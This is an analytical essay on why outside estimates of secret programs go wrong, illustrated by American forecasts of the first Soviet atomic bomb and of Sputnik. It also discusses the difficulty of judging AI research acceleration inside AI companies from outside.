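# Why Outsiders Misjudge Secret Programs: Mirror Imaging, Capacity Reasoning and Worst-Case Incentives

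## What outside estimates are and three ways they go wrong

A secret program is a technical effort whose owners withhold its methods, pace or results from the people who have to judge it. An outside estimate is a judgment of such a program's state or speed by people without full access to it. During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies produced outside estimates of Soviet bombs, aircraft and missiles. More recently, researchers and officials have tried to judge from outside how fast internal research at artificial intelligence (AI) companies is moving. Some of the Cold War estimates were badly wrong, and three errors recur in explanations of why. Estimators assume the other side works the way they would, infer a program's output from its capacity, or favor the conclusion their own institution rewards.

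An outside estimate answers one or more of four questions: what the program has now, how fast it is moving, when it will reach a milestone such as a first test, and how many of something it has made or will make. An estimator can get one of these right and another wrong. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA's) work on Soviet forces, American agencies between October 1954 and March 1957 expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was close to right. The agencies' later forecasts of how many missiles would follow were far too high.

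Those forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which the US intelligence agencies agree on jointly, with dissents on the record. For most of the 1950s, the intelligence branches of the armed services supplied the military figures and a CIA office drafted the text. In August 1951 the Director of Naval Intelligence formally dissented from a guarded passage on the risk of war, writing that the Soviet Union was unlikely to choose general war deliberately in 1952. Five months later the agencies jointly adopted much the same view. Checking an NIE against events therefore means checking the dissents as well as the agreed forecast.

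### The errors and the traces they leave

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) defines mirror imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. Heuer's example is from 1977, when US intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts tended to dismiss it because they could see no enemy against whom South Africa could effectively use a bomb. They were applying American reasoning, but South Africa's leaders had their own view of what their country needed.

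In a technical program, the same assumption extends to methods and pace. Suppose a drug company needed eight years to take a vaccine from first idea to first trial. When it hears that a rival began work on the same disease in 2020, its planners expect the rival's first trial in 2028. That date is too late if the rival bought half the work from a university, and probably too early if the rival's best chemist left in the first year. In either case, the planners took the eight years from their own company's history, and nobody can name a fact about the rival that supports the figure. The American estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb are the usual example. Heuer allows that mirror imaging may be the only option when analysts have no insight into the other side's thinking, but he asks them to put little confidence in the result.

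Capacity-equals-output reasoning assumes that a program produces as much as its resources allow. An aerial photograph shows a factory hall big enough to turn out 400 aircraft engines a year, and the analyst reports an output of 400. A shortage of a single alloy might hold the real figure at 150. More generally, the analyst observes a capacity C and reports kC, where k is the output per unit of capacity when everything goes well. True output is ukC, where u is the fraction of that ideal the factory achieves after idle machines, scrap, missing parts and decisions not to build. Reporting kC therefore assumes that u is one. The estimate can also be too low if there is a second hall that no one photographed, or if the workers have found a faster method than k allows for.

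The sign of this error is an estimate proportional to a resource, so that doubling the floor space doubles the estimate. In the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, an American overestimate of Soviet missiles, u was tiny because the Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile. The error also combines easily with mirror imaging, because an analyst who has never seen the rival's factory tends to take k from a factory at home.

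The third error comes from the interests of the estimator's institution. A worst-case estimate is close to the most dangerous plausible value instead of the most likely one, and a reassuring estimate is close to the least alarming plausible value. Two offices might have the same file on a neighbor's secret submarine program and agree that it will yield between four and twelve boats. The navy, which wants money for submarine hunters, reports twelve, while the finance ministry, which would have to find the money, reports five. Neither office has lied, and both figures fit the evidence.

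According to Garthoff, Cold War estimators justified leaning high by arguing that underestimating the most threatening case could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only lead to more preparation than necessary. That is a sensible reason to prepare for more than the likeliest threat but a poor reason to report a higher number, because the official who reads the estimate may add a safety margin without knowing that the analyst has already added one. Garthoff thinks policymakers should choose between the likeliest threat and the most dangerous one, but that intelligence officers at times made the choice themselves by hedging. Analysts can also face pressure to reach reassuring conclusions. Heuer gives the example of an overseas post reviewing its defenses against terrorists, where the people responsible for those defenses may well press the reviewers to find them satisfactory.

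To look for the influence of interests, one needs to compare estimates by organizations with different stakes, based on the same evidence. If the estimates match the organizations' interests, it is reasonable to suspect bias. During the missile gap, for example, Air Force intelligence gave the highest figures and the Army and Navy the lowest. But organizations with different interests also hire different specialists and look at different things, so this pattern alone does not prove that interests shaped the estimates.

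Any of these errors can make an estimate too high or too low. By Garthoff's account, American agencies underestimated Soviet military manpower in the early 1950s and overestimated it in the late 1950s. A trace shows where an estimate came from, but the estimate may still be right. Two vaccine programs may take eight years each, a factory may run at full capacity, and the navy may be right about the submarines. Only later evidence from archives, inspections, photographs or inside access can settle whether the estimate was wrong.

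### Bias, honest uncertainty and missing data

An unbiased estimate can also miss. If an analyst's best guess for a program is six years, with anything from two to ten plausible, and it takes nine, the guess was off but the outcome was within the stated range. One miss can't show whether an analyst is biased, because bias means missing in the same direction over many estimates, while uncertainty alone produces misses on both sides. The two are harder to tell apart because people state their uncertainty poorly. Heuer cites experiments in which people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 98 percent sure of, and the true value fell outside them 40 to 50 percent of the time.

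Missing data is a separate problem with a different remedy. Heuer distinguishes data-driven analysis from conceptually driven analysis. Judging an army division's combat readiness is data-driven. Analysts broadly agree on the procedure, so accuracy depends on getting the facts. Judging where a foreign government is heading is conceptually driven. Analysts have no agreed procedure, and the answer depends at least as much on each analyst's mental model (the working picture of how such things normally go) as on the facts. More facts improve data-driven judgments, but they may only make an analyst more confident in a conceptually driven one, because people tend to fit new facts to the model they already have.

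As a rough test, if an estimate changes when contrary facts arrive, the error probably came from a gap in the data. Heuer describes a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five failures to foresee a surprise attack, in which the estimates did not change. Whenever reports of preparations contradicted the analysts' broad assumptions, the analysts kept their assumptions. Heuer holds that major intelligence failures usually come from bad analysis, not poor collection. Garthoff blames the missile gap on both inadequate information and assumptions that tended toward the worst case.

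### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Everyone who reads an old estimate today knows what happened next, and that knowledge distorts their judgment. In one experiment that Heuer describes, psychologists gave people a 150-word account of the struggle between the British and the Gurkhas in India in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 percent. Telling other groups that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. Across six such experiments with 547 people, believing that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its apparent probability. Asking people to answer as though they did not know the outcome made little difference.

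Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972, 119 people estimated the probabilities of various outcomes. Of those who tried to recall their figures three to six months later, 84 percent remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had occurred. The subjects in these studies were students, not intelligence officers. Heuer thinks the results also apply to analysts, and he says that his own admittedly imperfect attempt to repeat one study with analysts supports them. For the history of secret programs, a dated document is therefore better evidence than an estimator's recollection, and it is fair to judge an estimate by what the evidence supported on that date.

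Selection bias is a further trap. Heuer points out that outsiders who do not regularly read intelligence reports judge their quality largely from post-mortems of known failures. Suppose agencies write a hundred estimates, ten go badly wrong, and historians write books about the ten. Readers cannot work out an error rate from those books, or even tell whether mirror imaging does harm, because the ninety sound estimates may have relied on it just as often. Heuer's own claim about failures of analysis is open to this objection, since it generalizes from failures. The fairly accurate missile dates of 1954 to 1957 are much less famous than the later missile gap.

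### AI research acceleration

For AI companies, the disputed quantity is usually the speed of progress. AI research acceleration is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. If a company's models gained 10 points a year on a capability test in the earlier period and gain 20 points a year now, the acceleration is 2. The pace of progress has doubled, but the models are not necessarily twice as capable. The result depends as much on the earlier period as on the present one, so a slow earlier period can make an ordinary current pace look impressive.

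Measuring the acceleration doesn't show how much of it AI caused, because a company may also speed up by hiring more people, buying more chips or having a good idea. To isolate AI's part, an estimator needs the rate the company would have reached this year without AI's help, which nobody can observe. If that rate is 12 points, AI accounts for 8 of the 10 extra points, or 80 percent of the acceleration, and it multiplied this year's rate by 20/12, or about 1.7. If the remaining research problems had grown harder and the rate without AI would have dropped to 8 points, AI's multiplier is 2.5, which is more than the total twofold acceleration. Two people can therefore agree on every observed number and still disagree widely about what AI contributed.

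METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treated the two questions separately in its assessment of the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR published the assessment in November 2026 after about eleven weeks with access to internal data. It estimated total acceleration in October 2026 at a factor of about 2 relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

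Outsiders have little of that data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the record of an expert workshop, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Company researchers often start using a new model before the public can, so judgments based on released models lag behind. The workshop's participants thought an enormous acceleration could happen inside companies with few visible effects. They also doubted that better data would settle the disagreement between people who expect a speed-up and people who expect a plateau, because the two groups hold different assumptions about how AI research works. In Heuer's terms, both groups' analysis is conceptually driven.

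Even a company's published case may rest on material that readers cannot examine. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, but readers got only summaries of the results, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens within the labs. He still defends the company's heavy redactions to METR's assessment, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster.

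### Kinds of evidence

The oldest evidence on the three errors is declassified estimates, which historians can compare with the later record. These comparisons show that an error occurred and how large it was, and any surviving drafting papers may also show the reasoning, but they don't show how often such errors happen. Inspections, like those in Iraq in 1991 and after 2003, provide an unusually firm later record of a program's buildings, equipment and documents, but they don't explain why outsiders misjudged it. Competitive reviews are more helpful for explaining errors, because when two groups start from the same files, much of the difference between their conclusions must come from their assumptions. In 1976, for example, a panel of outside critics known as Team B reviewed the CIA's evidence on Soviet forces. Testimony and theory can help explain motives, though witnesses often have a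 stake in how the story is told.

Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause because a psychologist can change one condition and hold the rest fixed, but they usually use students and small, artificial problems. Scored forecasts avoid the selection problem by counting successes as well as failures: people write down probabilities, and somebody later checks them against events. This works only for questions with a public answer, which secret programs seldom provide. The closest thing to an inspection of an AI company so far is METR's time inside Anthropic, but Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

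## American estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb, 1946 to 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, American intelligence had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The analysts had mirror-imaged by projecting the American bomb project onto the Soviet one, but the American timetable was a fairly good guide. Most of the error came from their belief that the Soviets were short of uranium and equipment and would therefore take years longer than the Americans had.

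### The forecasts

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became the CIA's analytical office in 1947, was responsible for the joint estimates of the American intelligence agencies. In October 1946 it first estimated when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, in one paragraph of a survey of Soviet weapons. The next spring it absorbed the intelligence staff of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces most of the forecasts that followed.

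| Issued | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953 and almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable |
| January 1949 | As in July 1948 |
| 1 July 1949 | As before, but mid-1951 at the earliest if the Soviets relied on one particular method |
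| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable |
| 20 September 1949 | As in August, three weeks after the test |

Steury treats the whole series as ORE's work, but according to Houghton's history of American atomic intelligence, *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), a joint committee of several agencies took over the estimates at the end of 1947. The CIA supplied the committee's chairman and permanent staff, so who did the analysis changed little. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee forecast in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951, about 16 months after they actually tested one.

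The first American forecast rested on the least information but was as close as any. Its range began in 1950, four months after the Soviet test. Steury observes that later analysis made the forecasts more precise but less accurate, mainly by giving more weight to 1953. The analysts also grew more confident, as Heuer would expect when a judgment rests mostly on assumptions.

In October 1949 the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error in predicting the first Soviet bomb had been only "a few months." Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, reports that the committee's chairman answered by reading out the estimate's later date, mid-1953. Hillenkoetter was counting from the earlier date, mid-1950, although in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948) he had told President Truman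 that a bomb by then was only "remotely possible." Because the estimate gave two dates three years apart, he could choose which one to defend.

### What the analysts had to go on

The former Manhattan Project staff had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers. But Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began, and the security ministry ran the bomb plants. By March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. So the analysts estimated what they could from a distance, such as industrial capacity, raw materials and the size of plants. They then needed a way to turn these estimates into a date for the first Soviet bomb.

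ORE admitted in October 1946 that its estimate was "at best educated guesswork." Its analysts had started from the current state of Soviet science and industry, the record of Soviet scientists and of the Germans working for them, and America's own experience. In Steury's view, they built the estimate around the American experience and made the other evidence fit it. Analysts were still working this way in July 1948, when Hillenkoetter told Truman that the agencies had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to make projections from their information.

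Houghton describes a memorandum of September 1945 in which 300 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, had already warned against using the American project to judge another country's progress. The Americans had begun without knowing whether a bomb would work. After Hiroshima everyone knew it would, so a second country could skip much of the laboratory work.

Uranium supply seemed a more reliable basis for estimates. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 percent. The Anglo-American Combined Development Trust took control of supplies elsewhere. Prewar geological surveys suggested that Soviet territory held little uranium, and in June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. According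 to a State Department cover note to the July 1949 estimate, Soviet supplies were 570 to 850 tons of oxide a year, and all but 100 to 150 tons came from East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Bulgaria.

The surveys were a poor guide, since by 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains. Western analysts had no direct evidence of these mines, although they knew that a former director of the Czechoslovak uranium mines was prospecting near Tashkent. Houghton adds that ore quality mattered less than American officials supposed, because low-grade ore can still be refined, though it takes longer.

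Even if accurate, the ore figures limited the number of bombs the Soviets could make much more than the date of the first. Analysts expected each ton of uranium put through a reactor to yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The first American plutonium bombs held about 6 kilograms, so one bomb needed the plutonium from 15 to 30 tons of uranium. An American-style production reactor held about 100 tons. The 514 tons of oxide in the June 1947 report contained more than 400 tons of uranium, enough to fill several such reactors. In 1948 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet reserves and therefore raised the maximum number of bombs the Soviets might have in 1955 to 20 or 50, depending on when they made the first. It still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first bomb.

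Steury thinks the late date probably reflects the analysts' trust in export controls. From April 1946 the Western powers restricted sales of equipment that might help produce uranium. A March 1948 report assumed that the controls were working and concluded that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory and experimental equipment. The analysts also had inside evidence, which Hillenkoetter relayed to Truman, that in the summer of 1947 the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. This was a very weak reason to expect delay, since a leader in a hurry may complain about a program that is moving fast.

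### The American timetable

The June 1947 report contains the clearest example of how the analysts used American experience. They believed the Soviets had made only enough uranium metal for a very small test reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. They estimated that "in the worst case," if the Soviets advanced from that point at the American rate, the earliest possible date for a single bomb was January 1950.

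The first Soviet reactor started in Moscow on 25 December 1946, according to *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* by Henry Lowenhaupt, a chemist who worked on the estimates. He and the other analysts did not know this date at the time, but it can now be used to compare the Soviet and American programs.

| | First reactor | First bomb test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 December 1942 | 16 July 1945 | 31½ months |
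| Soviet Union, as the analysts calculated in June 1947 | June 1947 | January 1950 | 31 months |
| Soviet Union, in fact | 25 December 1946 | 29 August 1949 | 32 months |

The Soviet interval was within a month of the American one, so the analysts' assumption about pace was nearly right. But they put the starting date five months too late. If they had added 31½ months to the true date, they would have forecast a test in early August 1949, about three weeks before it happened.

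The later "earliest" date seems to come from the same calculation. Lowenhaupt recalls a general feeling in 1948 and 1949 that the first Soviet reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, and he calls this crucial to the minimum estimate. Adding 31 months to November 1947 gives June 1950. The most probable date, mid-1953, was about 46 months after the actual test. Roughly ten of those months, from the test to mid-1950, come from misdating the first reactor. The other 36 are the extra time the analysts thought the Soviets would need compared with Americans.

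Pure mirror imaging, which would have assumed that the Soviets would match the American pace, would therefore have produced a better estimate. The analysts instead treated that pace as the fastest possible for the Soviets, then assumed that shortages would slow them down. They had little good evidence of how much.

Still, one matching interval is not a good reason to assume that another country will follow one's own timetable. The Soviets had poorer ore and weaker industry than the Americans, but they knew that a bomb could work and had spies in the American project that invented it. Burr estimates that espionage saved them a year or two. If they saved all of that time after their first reactor started, they would otherwise have needed 44 to 56 months to get from that point to their first test. Their advantages and disadvantages happened to cancel almost exactly, which nobody could have known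 in 1947.

### Graphite and heavy water

American habits misled the analysts more clearly about how the Soviets would make plutonium. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. The usual choices were very pure graphite and heavy water. By July 1949, according to the State Department note signed by R. Gordon Arneson, the agencies had "definite proof" of a large Soviet heavy-water program but had not heard even poor-quality rumors of reactor-grade graphite. The agencies calculated that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951.

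The Soviets did have a heavy-water program, but the plutonium for their first bomb came from a graphite reactor in the southern Urals. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb program, told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

Lowenhaupt thinks the analysts already had a clue pointing to a graphite reactor. The Soviets were specifying extremely pure materials for their uranium. Graphite reactors need that purity, while heavy-water reactors tolerate many more impurities. The Americans had learned to make very pure uranium and used it in both kinds. Lowenhaupt supposes that he and his colleagues expected the Soviets to do the same, so they never took the purity as a sign of graphite. This is mirror imaging in the strict sense, because they explained a Soviet choice by an American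 habit. The analysts still kept a graphite reactor in the estimate as an alternative, which is why the earliest date remained mid-1950.

Arneson's note has a second example. The agencies had evidence of a newly completed Soviet chemical plant that looked designed to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Arneson suggested that the agencies might be misreading the evidence, or that the Soviets, like the Americans during the war, had built an extraction plant "before they had anything to extract." The Soviets exploded a plutonium bomb eight weeks later.

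### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence about the scale of the program came from a chemical plant. In December 1946 an engineer from the former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, volunteered in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. American analysts knew that Germany's wartime atomic project had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal, and that Nikolaus Riehl, whose team had made that metal, was now working for the Soviets. By mid-January 1947 they had confirmed the report and learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled for purity.

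Steury compares this with a total American output of 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year, which slightly overstates the contrast. In Lowenhaupt's account, that figure covers only what American firms made for non-atomic uses, and one of the two producers sold most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American bomb production. Wartime Germany had also made about 5 tons of calcium a month for radio tubes and 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings.

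The calcium's purity was harder to explain away. Tiny amounts of boron in the calcium can pass into the uranium, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. German industry had never needed distilled calcium on this scale. By late 1947 Frank Spedding, an American specialist in uranium metallurgy, had analyzed samples and found them pure enough to meet American atomic standards. Shipping papers showed that three rail cars of calcium left Bitterfeld on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where Riehl's team was making uranium. A British agent inside the works later supplied monthly shipment figures, box by box.

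The analysts could work out from the calcium how much uranium the Soviets were preparing to process. Engineers at Bitterfeld had drawn up plans for calcium plants in the Soviet Union with a capacity of 30 tons a month, or about 25 tons after distillation. Each ton of distilled calcium could yield 2 tons or slightly more of uranium metal, so the plants could support the production of 50 to 60 tons of uranium a month. At 60 tons a month, the Soviets would have taken less than four years to use up all the uranium that American analysts credited them with.

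The June 1947 report inferred from the calcium evidence that the Soviets meant to build two reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. But it found that the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size, and concluded that the program was going badly. The two kinds of evidence still conflicted in mid-1949, when the Soviet stock of distilled calcium was enough for about 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate allowed 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible.

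The ore figure prevailed partly because it looked like settled science. The section's methods probably helped too. Engineering officers ran it, and Lowenhaupt says its scientists learned to judge how quickly a job could go by looking for bottlenecks. This is a sensible way to analyze a production line, where the scarcest input limits output. But when estimates of the inputs are uncertain, the lowest one determines the forecast. If analysts put the ore at half its true quantity, good evidence about calcium will not raise the forecast, because they will treat the calcium as surplus.

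The Americans could instead have inferred the Soviet ore supply from the calcium order. Soviet planners knew far more than the Americans about Soviet ore, and they were ordering calcium for a large uranium industry. Unless the planners were wasteful or incompetent, the order was evidence that they had the ore. Lowenhaupt regrets that nobody considered this possibility and blames hubris.

Evidence of capacity was a better, though inexact, guide to the program's size. American intelligence learned in 1956 that the first production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, a fifth of the 500 megawatts that analysts had inferred for the pair. Further reactors brought the total to perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. Anyone who took 500 megawatts as the actual output in 1949 would have greatly overestimated it, as Americans later overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles.

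The calcium orders also held a clue to the starting date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity limits based only on theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. The analysts thought the change came from experiments on a partial mock-up of a reactor, but the Moscow reactor had been running since December. If they had guessed that a reactor was already running, they could have added the American interval to February 1947 and arrived at September 1949. The connection is easy to see in hindsight, and the mock-up was a reasonable explanation at the time.

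### Other explanations of the failure

Espionage, the best-known reason for the Soviets' speed, cannot explain the whole error in the American forecast. Without the year or two that Burr says it saved, the Soviets would have tested between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years or more before the date the Americans had forecast. ORE wrongly held until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. But the analysts also argued that poor uranium ore would cancel any benefit from espionage, so knowing about the spies might not have changed the forecast much.

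They made the same argument about German scientists, about whom they had plenty of information. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist, traveled to Elektrostal in 1946 for a job interview, saw what Riehl was doing and fled to the West. American officers learned where other prominent Germans were working, in part from letters the scientists sent home. Steury believes that this should have warned the analysts, because the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had been "on the verge" of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. Houghton's account contradicts that claim about Heisenberg. American investigators in Europe had found the German bomb project far behind their own, and they had captured its leading physicists themselves. Riehl's team was valuable mainly for making uranium metal, and the calcium shipments had already shown that this work was under way.

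Houghton puts more weight on disdain for Soviet science and industry. He quotes a joke of the time that Americans need not fear Soviet atomic bombs in suitcases, because the Soviets had yet to invent the suitcase. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress at the end of the war that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. His doubts were mostly about their factories. In May and June 1945 he had heard from executives of the companies that built the American bomb plants. The president of DuPont said his company had needed 27 months and the help of at least 10,000 other firms to build one plutonium works. He thought the Soviets would need four or five years even with the basic plans. An executive of Union Carbide estimated that the Soviets would need ten years for another type of plant if they had to develop it themselves.

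These men knew their own plants very well but knew little about Soviet industry. They assumed that the Soviets would have to build what the Americans had built, and then discounted their ability to do it. The first assumption was mirror imaging of method. In June 1948 Groves was still arguing publicly that the Soviets would need at least a decade, even with complete blueprints.

Several American scientists made much better forecasts without secret information. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists under the Nobel laureate James Franck told the Secretary of War that the Soviets would need three or four years at most. That November the chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate that they would need three. According to Houghton, such scientists had often studied or worked with Soviet physicists before the war and knew how good they were. But many also wanted international control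 of atomic weapons, and the prospect of an early Soviet bomb strengthened the case for it. Groves opposed international control, and his long forecast supported that position. The forecasts matched the forecasters' politics fairly closely, so the scientists' accuracy does not show that they were less biased than Groves.

Disdain helps explain why American leaders felt no hurry to rebuild their atomic intelligence after the war. It is a less convincing explanation of the official dates, because ORE would have forecast a bomb in the 1960s if it had shared Groves's opinion. Milder disdain may still have encouraged the analysts to add three years to the American timetable. The British forecast gives this some support, since it also rested mainly on a shortage of uranium but predicted a bomb two and a half years before the American "most probable" date. If the British meant January 1951 as their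 best guess and not as an earliest date, the uranium shortage alone did not require a forecast of 1953.

Even the estimators' earliest date for a Soviet bomb was too late, although they believed they were erring on the side of caution. Arneson wrote that military planners put a "premium on being safe" and that the estimators therefore assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

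Steury suggests that the analysts, who came mostly from science and engineering, may have been unused to information from agents. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, gave this some support a month after the test, when he complained that the estimates of Soviet uranium had rested entirely on geological reasoning. But distrust of agents does not explain the Bitterfeld case well. The staff believed the reports about calcium, checked them in a laboratory and used them to tighten export controls. In 1948 American and British officers planned to have the agent at Bitterfeld slip neutron-absorbing boron into the shipments, but he refused. The staff doubted only that the Soviets had enough ore to use all that calcium.

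Another explanation is that the Soviet bomb was a low priority. Steury counts about 80 ORE estimates between 1946 and 1949 and finds that none dealt specifically with it. ORE was busy with the Berlin blockade, the Italian elections and the risk of war in Europe. But the count overstates the neglect, because the joint committee issued a report on Soviet atomic energy every six months and Lowenhaupt's colleagues spent years tracing a single metal.

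The government was weaker at collecting and sharing information. After the war it broke up the organization that had tracked the German project, and by the end of 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission was withholding information even when the CIA asked for it. A larger and better coordinated effort might have found the mines in the Urals. Analysts didn't need such an effort to notice the conflict between the calcium and the ore, because they had included both in their own report two years before the test.

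## Sputnik: what the estimates said and who was surprised

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The launch shocked the American public, and newspapers accused the CIA of giving no warning. But in March US intelligence agencies had written that the Soviets could orbit a satellite that year. Unlike their forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb, this estimate was about right, but few people outside the government knew it existed.

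### The estimates

The Soviet plan to launch a satellite was public. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President* (1957) recounts that scientists meeting in Rome in October 1954 recommended that countries consider launching small satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research program that would run from July 1957 to December 1958. In July 1955 the United States announced that it would launch one, and the Soviet Union soon announced the same. American analysts had to judge whether the Soviets could do it, and when.

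Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017) reconstructs the analysts' judgments from declassified documents. The main judgments came from the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence and from two CIA National Intelligence Estimates, *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) and *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957).

| Date | Who made the judgment | Judgment |
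|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1954 | Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official | A small satellite within three years is "almost certainly feasible" |
| 20 December 1955 | Joint estimate | The Soviets "could have a relatively uninstrumented vehicle by 1958" and one that gathers scientific data by 1963 |
| January 1956 | Office of Scientific Intelligence | They could launch "in late 1956 or early 1957" if they spare no cost or effort |
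| October 1956 | Office of Scientific Intelligence | They have "the capability of orbiting a small vehicle, in early 1957" |
| 12 March 1957 | Joint estimate | They have "the capability of orbiting, in 1957," a satellite that could gather scientific data |
| 5 July 1957 | Allen Dulles, director of the CIA | The evidence is too thin to say when they will probably launch |

Ryan and Keeley summarize this record by saying that the government knew a Soviet satellite would probably be in orbit by the end of 1957. That is stronger than what the agencies wrote. In March they said that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957 and would probably make a major effort to be first. Together these statements point to a launch that year, but the agencies did not draw that conclusion. In a May 1958 review of its Soviet estimates, the CIA admitted that its analysts had been very proud of the result although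 they had never predicted a launch.

Counting the March estimate as a prediction is a kind of capacity reasoning, because it treats the ability to launch a satellite as a forecast that the Soviets would launch one. In this case, though, the capability and the launch nearly coincided. The Soviets launched Sputnik on an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket built to carry a warhead to another continent, about six weeks after that type of missile first flew successfully on 21 August. That date suggests that the forecasts of a capability in "early 1957" were several months too early.

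In the six months before the launch, the analysts received more clues but could not settle on a date. In April they saw preparations for either an ICBM test or a satellite launch. In May Dulles told the president about activity at a second launch site, Tyuratam, which U-2 spy planes had found. On 17 July the CIA reported a Soviet scientist's remark that the launch would come "this September or October." But on 30 September it reported another Soviet scientist's statement that the satellite was still undergoing tests. Sputnik went up four days later. Ryan and Keeley write that the analysts had strategic warning (they knew a launch was coming) but not tactical warning (they did not know the date).

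### Estimators, officials and the public

The estimators expected a Soviet satellite. A few hours before the launch, Herbert Scoville, a senior official in the Office of Scientific Intelligence, told a presidential committee that an announcement at any time would not surprise his office.

Some of his colleagues may have known more than the estimates contained. Eloise Page, who worked in a CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, recalled years later that by May 1957 the unit knew the launch angle and had a launch window of 20 September to 4 October. She said that Colonel Jack White, who headed the missile division, refused to circulate the information because it came from the Soviets and he believed nothing they said publicly. Ryan and Keeley note that the earliest report they could find with such dates is from July. Page also tied 20 September to the centenary of a Soviet rocket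 pioneer, which Dulles had placed on 17 September. Her account is plausible, but she probably remembered the evidence as stronger than it was.

Administration officials also expected a Soviet satellite, but they did not know when it would be launched. On 9 October a reporter asked President Eisenhower whether he had known that a launch was imminent. "Not imminent," he answered, according to *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1957). He said various people had told him for months that the Soviets were working on a satellite, but he was not sure that anyone had told him officially. In fact, the National Security Council, where he met his senior defense and foreign-policy officials, had discussed the Soviet program with him on 10 May (National Security Council, 1957). Dulles warned at that meeting that if the Soviets orbited a satellite and the Americans did not even try, Moscow would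 boast that its scientists were superior.

The day after the news conference, Dulles told the National Security Council (1957) that the launch had been no surprise. He said that the agencies had expected the Soviets to be capable of one any time after November 1957. If the minutes are accurate, the Soviets had launched a month before the date in the estimate he was taking credit for. None of the estimates that Ryan and Keeley reproduce gives that date, so Dulles or the note-taker may have made a mistake.

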